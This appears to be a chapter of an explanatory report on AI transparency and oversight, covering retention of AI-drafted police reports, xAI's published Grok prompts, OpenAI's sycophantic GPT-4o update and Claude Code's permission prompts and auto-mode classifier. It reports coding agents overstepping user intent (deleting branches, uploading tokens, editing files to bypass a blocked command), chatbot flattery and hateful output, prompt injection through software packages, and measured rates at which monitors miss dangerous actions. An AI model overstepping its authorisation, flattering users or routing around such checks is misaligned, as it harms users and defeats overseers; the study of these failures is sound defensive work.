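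Turning it on is not quite enough, because another setting deletes each draft when the recordings behind it reach the end of their retention period. A department that uses this second setting and keeps reports longer than video would break the law, and Axon warns such departments not to use it. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative to seal part of a case also deletes the original draft, unless someone downloads it first. The guide is unclear about which version the software keeps when an officer asks for a shorter draft, or discards one and generates another. The law defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which suggests it means the earliest version.

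The software saves only that original and none of the edited versions. Anyone can still compare the original with the signed report to see what changed, but they can't see who made each change if more than one person, such as the officer and a supervisor, edited the text. A more serious gap is that Draft One does not store the notes an officer types or dictates before the model writes. Suppose the draft includes a knife that nobody on the recording mentions. The log shows that the officer added something but not what she added, so a reader can't tell whether she reported the knife or the model invented it. The law does not require agencies to keep these notes.

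Some departments have responded by restricting the tools. The San Diego Police Department's December 2025 order, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, bars staff from using any AI program the department has not approved. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse to accept any AI-assisted narratives. Elsewhere, much depends on Axon's default settings. FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that about three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers and so very few IT staff. An officer without IT training who sets up the software may never find the retention setting.

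An agency that keeps its first drafts can measure how well its officers review them. Someone could check 100 drafts against their recordings, mark the errors and omissions, and count how many remain in the signed reports. If the drafts contained 40 errors and 25 remained, the officers would have corrected 37.5% of them, regardless of how much of the text they changed. Neither the Manchester trial nor the study of senior officers measured this. California's law requires agencies to keep first drafts but does not require this test.

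## Grok and the publication of a chatbot's instructions

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, publishes instructions that its chatbot, Grok, receives before it writes. Grok answers questions in its own app and on the social network X, which xAI owns. xAI began publishing the instructions in May 2025, after Grok brought up South African politics in replies about baseball and tax. Unlike the housing association or Citizens Advice, xAI trains its own model, but people reading Grok's answers can't inspect that model, just as a housing officer can't inspect the one they use.

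### Where the instructions sit

A chatbot's system prompt typically states the chatbot's name, the date, the tools it can use, the tone it should take and the requests it should refuse. Before each reply, software places this text at the start of the model's input, followed by the conversation so far and any search results. The model processes all of it as one text, but markers separate the company's part from the user's, and the model is trained to give the company's part more weight. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from the developer of a product, then the user's, and gives no authority to untrusted text, such as a web page the model reads.

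Training changes a model's weights, and the effects stay in every product built on that model. A system prompt does not change the weights and works only while the software supplies it. Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that editing the prompt can quickly change a chatbot's behaviour without a full update. This also makes mistakes easy, since one careless sentence can affect millions of replies within minutes.

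According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated summary of xAI's public files, the published instructions are templates in which code fills in blanks and may include or skip whole passages. A reader who has every template therefore still doesn't know exactly what text the model received for a particular reply.

### Publishing the rules and showing one request

Suppose the housing association publishes its assistant's standing instructions, including a rule to keep letters under a hundred words. A tenants' group could read the rule and warn that letters this short will leave out exceptions, without seeing any letters or waiting for someone to be harmed.

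The housing officer, by contrast, has a draft that omits the exception for people who were in hospital, and she needs to see what the model received for that letter: the standing instructions, the passages from the search and her own request. If she can also edit the instructions, she can remove the word limit and generate the letter again. If the exception appears in several new drafts but in none made with the limit, the limit probably caused the omission. One new draft wouldn't be enough to tell, because drafts vary from run to run.

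An officer who edits the instructions to remove the limit may also delete the rule about copying deadlines word for word, and if ten officers had ten versions, errors would be harder to trace. The association could let officers test changes on a copy, log each version and have someone approve any change to the shared instructions. Even then, a change might not help. In one case, clinicians used GPT-4's drafts less often after a rewrite of its instructions.

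xAI chose publication. Anyone can read the templates, but a person who sees an odd reply from Grok on X cannot open the full text behind it or change a line and try again.

### The changes of February and May 2025

In February 2025, before xAI had published Grok's instructions, users asked the chatbot to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation on X. They found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and said xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out.

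In mid-May, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no good evidence. When someone asked about a baseball pitcher's pay, Grok's reply discussed attacks on farmers and did not mention baseball. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or release the wording.

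The company posted this statement late on 15 May in California, though The Decoder (2025) and some other outlets date it to 16 May. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and track changes to them, so that the public could comment on every change. It also admitted someone had bypassed its review of prompt changes, and promised extra checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

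Publication would not necessarily have exposed the May change. If staff copy prompts to GitHub by hand, someone who bypasses the review can also skip the copying. The public file shows an unauthorised change only if the system generates the file from the prompt in use.

### The posts of July 2025

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That Sunday, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompts, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025), a report by The Verge. The new lines instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated. The Verge cautioned that xAI might have made other changes without publishing them.

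On Tuesday 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped Grok's replies that evening. The new instruction about politically incorrect claims seemed the obvious cause, and Czopek's article two days later linked its addition to the posts.

xAI gave a different explanation late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update had unexpectedly added old, discarded instructions to the bot's input, and they stayed there for 16 hours. Engineers then ran what are called ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones change the result. They blamed three instructions, whose wording Willison (2025) also preserves:

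- A statement that Grok would "tell it like it is" and did not mind offending politically correct people.
- An order to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and match them in the reply.
- An order to write "just like a human", to be engaging and to avoid repeating what the post already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to echo earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. The second line sounds harmless and would usually be good advice for a chatbot. It becomes dangerous when the post is hateful, which nobody would discover by testing it on polite questions. (In explaining the effect, xAI put the phrase "follow the tone and context" in quotation marks, but none of the three lines contains those words.)

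The timing fits xAI's account fairly well. The published lines appeared about 31 hours before the code update went live, and the problem was at its worst after the update. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. in California is 3 p.m. there, or 6 p.m. on the east coast, about when Grok's account began calling its earlier posts an error. Still, the published and unpublished lines may have worked together. xAI gave no figures from its experiments, so outsiders cannot check which lines mattered most. According to The Decoder, xAI had restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers by 15 July, which suggests that it did not consider that permission the main cause.

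### What the published text revealed

| Change or fault in 2025 | What outsiders could learn from xAI's published prompts |
|---|---|
| 14 May: unauthorised order about a political topic | Nothing, because publication began the next day |
| 6 July: new lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims | The wording, within a day |
| 7 July: a code update restores old instructions | Nothing about the line on offending people, which was not in the files |
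| July: Grok 4 searches for Musk's opinions before answering | The wording of xAI's later correction, but not how common the fault had been |

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison checked the history of the published prompts and could not find the line about offending people. He concluded that xAI's manual publishing was inadequate and recommended updating the files automatically whenever a new prompt went into use. An outsider studying the published files on 8 July would have had the wrong evidence and could easily have blamed the visible line with confidence.

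But the published history also allowed Willison to find the gap. Without it, nobody outside xAI could have shown that the text the company blamed was missing from the public record.

Soon after Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought about a subject. xAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. According to xAI, both problems came from how the model interpreted a question, which a reader could not have worked out from its instructions.

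xAI treated the first problem by adding a line to the prompt. Responses should come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", as Willison (2025) quotes it. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the change under a headline that attributes the claim of a cure to xAI. A line like this gives outsiders a useful clue, because a company seldom forbids something its model never does. It doesn't prove that the behaviour has stopped.

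Reading the files is more reliable than asking the chatbot. On 8 July, Grok's account blamed the offensive posts on "an earlier model iteration", but xAI later blamed instructions. The May reply about a "rogue employee" was closer to the company's statement, but Grok may have found that statement on X.

The clearest case for publication came later, in January 2026, when reporters read Grok's published safety rules as it faced criticism over sexualised images. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reports that the rules banned sexual material involving children as their highest priority. They also required Grok to assume good intent when users asked for images of young women. According to the rules, the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. A child-protection specialist could object to that wording without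 access to the model. Nobody could tell from the text alone whether it had caused any particular image, but a company can fix a bad rule without that proof.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because of a fault that the chatbot's instructions would not have revealed. The chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release and withdrawal. The company began releasing the update to its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

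OpenAI traced the fault to training. In this training, the model writes answers, several signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can criticise it or praise it. The main signal scores criticism at 0.9 and praise at 0.7, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, then:

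score for criticism = 0.9 − 0.4w

score for praise = 0.7 + 0.2w

Criticism scores higher than praise only when w is below one third. Raising w above that point can therefore make the model flatter someone without any change to its instructions.

If OpenAI had published ChatGPT's prompt, readers might have noticed the Sunday edit and guessed that something was wrong, but they could not have found the cause in the prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document of about 28,000 words on how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, but it did not prevent the fault.

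Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI's mistake was failing to act on the testers' doubts more than failing to detect the fault. It has since said that it will let such doubts block a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts. Changing both makes sense because a prompt can restrain a trained tendency without removing it.

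The Grok files have the same limit. The Decoder noted after the July apology that xAI still disclosed little about Grok's training.

### How closely a model follows its instructions

A published prompt is a good guide to a chatbot's behaviour only if the model follows it, and the evidence that models do so is mixed. In Seegmiller and colleagues' study of medical messages, new instructions made small models ask about symptoms more often but did not make them give fewer medical assessments. Someone who read only the instructions would have expected better drafts than the models produced.

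Grok's history shows that instructions can also have large effects. The New York Times tracked how Grok's answers changed as xAI edited the prompt, and The Decoder's summary gives an example. On 8 July 2025, Grok answered that the number of genders was potentially infinite. By 11 July, after xAI had told it not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two. xAI also switched from Grok 3 to Grok 4 between those dates, so the prompt may not be the only cause of the change.

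With published prompts, a researcher can give one fixed version of a model the old prompt and then the new one, ask the same hundred questions several times with each, and compare the answers. This separates the effect of the wording from the effect of a new model, which reading the files can't do. The results could still differ from what users see if the company adds hidden text or changes the model.

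The more rules a prompt contains, the less likely a model is to follow all of them, just as a longer legal answer is more likely to contain an unsupported claim. If a model follows each of 20 rules 99% of the time and its lapses are unrelated, it follows all 20 in about 82% of answers (0.99²⁰). When a simple program can check the result, that check is a better safeguard than another sentence in the prompt.

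### Anthropic's published prompts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, its list covered 13 models by June 2026, with one to four updates for each. Willison has turned the list into separate files so readers can see what changed between versions, and he used them to write detailed notes on the differences between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Few users will compare two long prompts, but they can benefit if someone like him does and tells them about a worrying change.

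Anthropic's list does not cover its API, the service through which other companies send requests to Claude from their own products. Anthropic's page would not show the instructions for a housing association's assistant built this way, so the association would have to publish them itself. xAI's files are more useful to companies building on an API in one respect, because they have included text that xAI inserts before requests sent through its API, as Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records. Companies building on Grok might otherwise not know that the model receives anything besides their own instructions.

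The published Claude prompts also leave out descriptions of the tools available to the model. Willison reported this omission in 2025, and it remained in 2026. If a tool description limits searches to recent events, for example, the model may answer a question about benefits from memory, and a reader of the main prompt won't see why.

Some of the text that shapes a chatbot's behavior never appears in its prompt. In 2025, a user extracted from Claude Opus 4.5 a document of about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that described the character and values the model should have. Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that the company had used it in training. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of Claude's "constitution", which covers similar topics. People can learn from such a document what the company was aiming for, but not how far training succeeded.

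Most large developers publish less. The institute found no published system prompts for the deployed models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI asks developers to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but this does not make the prompt public. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code.

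### Whether Grok's files are current

xAI promised in May 2025 that the public could review every change to Grok's prompts. An autumn 2025 copy of xAI's GitHub page lists the prompt files as last updated on 2 September. The Future of Life Institute gives December 2025 as the latest update in its evidence, which runs to 3 June 2026. SourcePulse's copy from the end of May agrees, with the last change "6 months ago".

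Meanwhile, xAI introduced a newer model. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI's report on the model's safety tests, is dated 7 April 2026, about four months after the last recorded update to the prompts. xAI may have kept using the old text, but the model can run in both single-agent and multi-agent modes, so it would be a little surprising if none of its instructions had changed. At least until June 2026, nobody outside the company had good reason to treat the files as complete or current.

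The promised public feedback also seems to have had little effect, and xAI doesn't have to answer people who review the text. In autumn 2025, the project's page listed 46 open issues, which are usually questions or complaints, and 25 open proposals for changes to the files. SourcePulse later rated the project's responsiveness as "Inactive".

xAI could make the files much easier to trust by publishing them automatically, as Willison suggested. It could also attach a short code to each reply, calculated from the template behind it. Changing even one word would change the code, so a reader could check whether a reply came from the published version. An independent auditor would still need to confirm that xAI calculated the codes from the text in use.

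### The case against publishing

Competitors can copy published instructions. This should worry xAI, which also has its own model, less than a small company that builds on someone else's. The small company's instructions may have taken months to write and may account for much of what makes its product different. xAI's licence lets others reuse its prompts but requires them to share their modified versions on the same terms. Prompts also tend to suit one model and may work poorly with another. A small company could show its instructions to customers or an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, which would allow some scrutiny without helping rivals.

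Manipulation is a more serious concern, which is why the Government Digital Service keeps GOV.UK Chat's instructions private. A person who knows a rule's exact wording can look for a request that falls just outside it. Supporters of publication can reply that determined users often extract prompts anyway, as happened with Grok in February 2025. Babuschkin wrote at the time that xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what xAI asked Grok to do.

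That reply is weaker than it sounds, because extraction takes effort and can give unreliable results. Willison reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, refused to reveal its prompt. He then added that a display fault might explain it, or that the model might have searched for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt and repeated that. Publishing an accurate copy removes this uncertainty for both honest readers and attackers. A company could keep a few security rules private and publish the rest, but it should state which subjects the private rules cover. The rules most worth publishing govern what the chatbot tells people, such as how it treats news sources or when it may leave out an exception.

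John Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objected to the trust that publishing prompts invites. After the May incident, xAI had offered published prompts as its main reason for people to trust Grok, but in July it turned out that xAI had not published all of them. This is the most damaging criticism of xAI's approach, because an incomplete file can mislead someone who would otherwise have remained suspicious. It supports dating the files, listing what they leave out and generating them from the live system more than it supports keeping everything secret. Even with a complete file, people would still need to test Grok's answers, since they discovered both the search for Musk's opinions and ChatGPT's flattery from the chatbots' behavior.

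## Claude Code and the approval of an agent's actions

A housing officer who approves a faulty letter can sometimes send a correction before anyone acts on it. When a person approves an AI agent's action, the harm may be complete a second later. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes a task in ordinary language, then reads and edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer until it has finished.

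Suppose a developer at the housing association asks a coding agent to remove out-of-date policies from the files that the letter-writing assistant searches. The agent finds a folder named "old" and proposes a command to delete it. The folder also contains the only copy of the rule on late challenges from people in hospital, which is still in force. If she approves the command and there is no backup, the rule is lost. The approval request shows her only the command and the folder's name, and it may be the sixtieth that afternoon. Nearly all the others were for harmless actions, such as running a test or listing files.

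Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes mistakes from the company's incident log. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to agents that were trying to help but went further than the user intended. Stating what the user has consented to seems to reduce this behaviour. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), removing that statement from otherwise matching tasks raised Claude Code's rate of unauthorised actions from 0% to 17.1%.

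### Prompts, plans and sandboxes

The original safeguard was the permission prompt. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reports that, by default, a user had to approve each file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's documentation, *permission modes*, now calls this Manual mode.

A user can also ask for a plan first. The agent then reads files and runs commands to explore, but normally can't edit the project until she approves its written plan. She can rewrite the plan, send it back or accept it. If she accepts it, she chooses whether to review each edit herself or leave the steps to an automated check. If the plan were to "delete the old folder", the association's developer could ask what the folder contains. But she would have no reason to question a plan to "remove out-of-date policies",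 because that is what she wants and the mistake is in the command that carries it out.

A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs, whether or not anyone approved it. It could confine the agent to the project folder and stop it contacting unknown servers. These limits are predictable because they don't depend on anyone's judgement. However, a sandbox that allows useful deletions inside the project folder also allows harmful ones. Someone also has to update the configuration whenever the agent needs to reach something new.

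### The automated check

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, makes most of these decisions for the user. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan in recent versions, though organisations configured for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

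Claude Code first applies any fixed rules the user has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that users can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Almost everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier.

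The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the contents so that hostile text could not influence it. As a result, the classifier would have to judge the deletion of the "old" folder without information about which policies are in it. The default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, so the classifier might well stop the command. But it would first have to decide whether "remove out-of-date policies" had authorised the deletion.

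The classifier works in two stages to limit false alarms. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about what the first flags. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly stopped about 850, and the second reduced that to about 40.

The second stage also releases some dangerous actions. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the full check let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

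When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once she approves the action in question. She can also open a list of recent blocks and allow one of them. If the agent is running unattended with nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run but the agent carries on working. (In March, Anthropic said that it ended such runs.)

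### What the approval rates show

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97%, while users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown. The company infers that many people approve commands by reflex. That is plausible, but users who studied every request would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless.

The same level of attention could produce both the rejection rate for single commands and the higher rate for plans, because one plan covers many steps. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each of 16 unrelated steps, she would object to at least one of them in 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Users may also send a plan back because they prefer another design, which is seldom a reason to reject a single command.

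Reviewing plans still seems a better use of a person's attention than approving individual actions. Plans come less often, are in ordinary language, and are easy to change because the work hasn't started. However, there is no measure of how many dangerous plans users catch.

Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any program written in a language such as Python, and such a program can do nearly anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off altogether.

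Some experienced users seem to approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises an earlier Anthropic study. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly going in the wrong direction, but it would not save the folder, because the deletion would finish before the developer could react.

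### People against the classifier

For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

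Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it could have another cause. Anthropic does not say how the research company chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

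Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved and that people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Having a person review every request in addition to using the classifier therefore adds about half a percentage point, and that person would have to read all the harmless requests too.

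People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people too, like the subtle errors that two housing officers both overlook, so a second check would probably help least with the commands that the first one misses.

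However, six rejections is a small count. Even if each of the 116 commands counts as a separate test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. But they may not be separate tests. If the testers saw commands from a short list, most of the classifier's misses could be the same one or two commands, and we would learn little about any others from the six rejections. Anthropic does not publish the list. The testers also saw every prompt, so the result can't show how well someone would do with only a few doubtful requests a day.

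If users had the final say on every command the classifier blocked and behaved as the testers did, they would have approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands. They would probably be more careful after a run of blocks, because they would know something was wrong. Claude Code relies on this extra care whenever it goes back to asking the user for approval, but the study did not test whether users are more careful then.

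### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. The testers were also working outside their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database disappeared, and they lacked the local knowledge that makes human approval useful. A developer at the association might remember that the hospital rule is in the "old" folder, which neither a hired tester nor the classifier could know.

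Still, the commands were supposed to be obviously dangerous, so unfamiliarity with the project can hardly explain why 86% of the testers approved them. More importantly, Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side in this test. At Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of those blocks were mistakes.

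Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

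Even if the grading model made no mistakes, the two modes would be hard to compare because these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 manual sessions are flagged and six of those involve serious harm, while 400 of 10,000 auto mode sessions are flagged and ten involve serious harm. Auto mode would have the lower share (2.5% against 6%) but more sessions with serious harm. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept approving actions by hand may have done so because their work was riskier.

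### Tests by outsiders

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode soon after its release with 128 deliberately vague requests. The goal of each request was clear, but its exact target or risk was not. One request, for example, was to remove out-of-date policies. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions in the test never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for a clean-up was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files and got the same result. Of the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks differ from ordinary use, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has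 changed the classifier since April, but edits inside the project folder still mostly bypass it.

| What the check faced | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overstepping (Anthropic, March) | 17% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (Anthropic, August) | 7% |
| Actions on deliberately vague requests (Ji and colleagues, April) | 81% |

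The classifier seems to do well when a command looks dangerous but badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. A person who knows her own project has the greatest advantage in those latter cases, which Anthropic's experiment with testers did not cover.

The text of a command can also look harmless when its effects are not. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which runs whatever clean-up steps a project's Makefile contains. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. Anthropic instructs its classifier to look at any program the agent wrote earlier in the session. But if the Makefile existed before the session, the classifier does not receive its contents, even when the agent has read them.

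Wu and colleagues built Caper, a tool that runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and records what it changes. A language model then compares those changes with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state. Of 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a program, 73 ended in harm with no approval step, 64 with auto mode and seven with Caper instead. The difference was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 10% with Caper.

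Making the approving model stricter was no substitute for showing it a command's effects. Each of the 102 tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. The model blocked 61.8% of the twins when it read the whole conversation but no record of effects, and 1% when it had the record. This resembles the maze experiments, in which people caught more wrong answers once the display made the fault easy to see.

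Wu and colleagues were also testing their own product, partly on tasks they had designed to contain hidden harm. They ran auto mode with an agent and a classifier model from other companies, so the results are better evidence about its design than about how often Claude Code fails. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, such as a message to another server, and it could miss a malicious program that does nothing harmful during the trial run but causes damage later.

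### Willison's objections

Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

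Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test that risk. None of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. With auto mode and all permission checks off, attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Because the models resisted nearly all attacks without auto mode, the test could hardly show how much protection auto mode added.

Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests. The command looks routine, but it downloads and runs a malicious program that sends out all the data it can reach. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. In March, he had made a similar point about the default rules, which let an agent install the packages on a project's list. If the project hasn't fixed the exact versions, the agent may install a newly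 compromised one.

Willison's remedy is to limit what the agent can reach. A stolen package can't send out customer records if the agent has no access to them or can't contact unknown servers. In late August, he reported that an outside researcher had got past auto mode, and agreed that only a sandbox is safe where attackers may be involved (Willison, 2026). This seems right for attacks, since a fixed limit works the same way however persuasive the hidden instructions are. A sandbox would not have protected the hospital rule, because the rule was inside the folder the agent needed to change. Claude Code lets users combine a sandbox with auto mode, and the two cover rather different faults.

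### Reviewing production changes in person

Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on). In March, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been approving every action carefully.

This advice may still be sound even though the company's own test found that people miss six dangerous commands out of seven. The testers met the dangerous command without warning among many routine ones. A developer who is about to change the association's live tenancy database knows that this step matters, so she can set aside ten minutes, check that a backup exists and ask a colleague to look. No one has measured how much these conditions help, but people probably do better under them.

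She can write a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands, even in auto mode. But such rules match the command as written, so a rule for "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, may not catch the same action inside a script. If a change to the live database must never run without her, it is safer not to give the agent the database password.

### Tying an approval to one exact item

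Suppose the developer opens the "old" folder, moves the hospital rule somewhere safe and confirms that the remaining 40 policies are out of date. She approves the deletion. Before the command runs, a colleague who doesn't know about the deletion saves a current policy in the same folder. The command is unchanged, but it now deletes 41 files, including one the developer never saw.

To prevent this, the association's software could calculate a short code, called a hash, from the names and contents of the 40 files when she approves the deletion. It would repeat the calculation just before deleting anything and stop if the codes differed. Her approval would then apply only to the files as she had reviewed them.

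*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for actions that cannot be undone. A log entry such as "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved, so the design stores a record of the exact item, the evidence shown to the reviewer, the version of the rules in force and the steps the workflow took. A separate program compares this record with the pending action and carries out the action only if everything matches. If the reviewer edited the item, the record must also show that applying those edits to the old version produces the one about to take effect.

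This works only if that separate program alone holds the password or token that permits the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code usually run commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the check. The researchers reconstructed such records for 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance, and tested part of the design on artificial workflows. This shows that the records are feasible but doesn't establish that they prevent mistakes in a working system.

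Claude Code ties approvals to particular actions more loosely. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to lift a block on a force-push has to name the branch, so "you can force-push" is not enough. That permission normally covers one force-push, and the next needs new permission. If another program alters a command after the check has reviewed it, Claude Code can refuse to run it. These rules address the fault behind most of the 17%, where the classifier treated consent for one thing as consent for another. But a classifier still has to interpret what the user said, and it can misinterpret it.

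A prohibition that exists only in the conversation can also get lost. If the developer tells the agent not to delete anything until she has checked with a colleague, the classifier treats that as a reason to block deletions. But Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, and if her message disappears, the block no longer applies. A written rule that forbids the command would stay in force.

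The drawback of exact approvals is that every change to the item requires a new request. If the association's hash included the time someone last opened each file, a colleague would cancel the approval just by reading a policy, and the developer would soon be clicking through repeat requests without looking. If the hash covered only the folder's name, it would not change when the forty-first file was added. Someone who knows the work has to decide which changes should require the developer's approval again.

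## Rules that accept human review in place of model inspection

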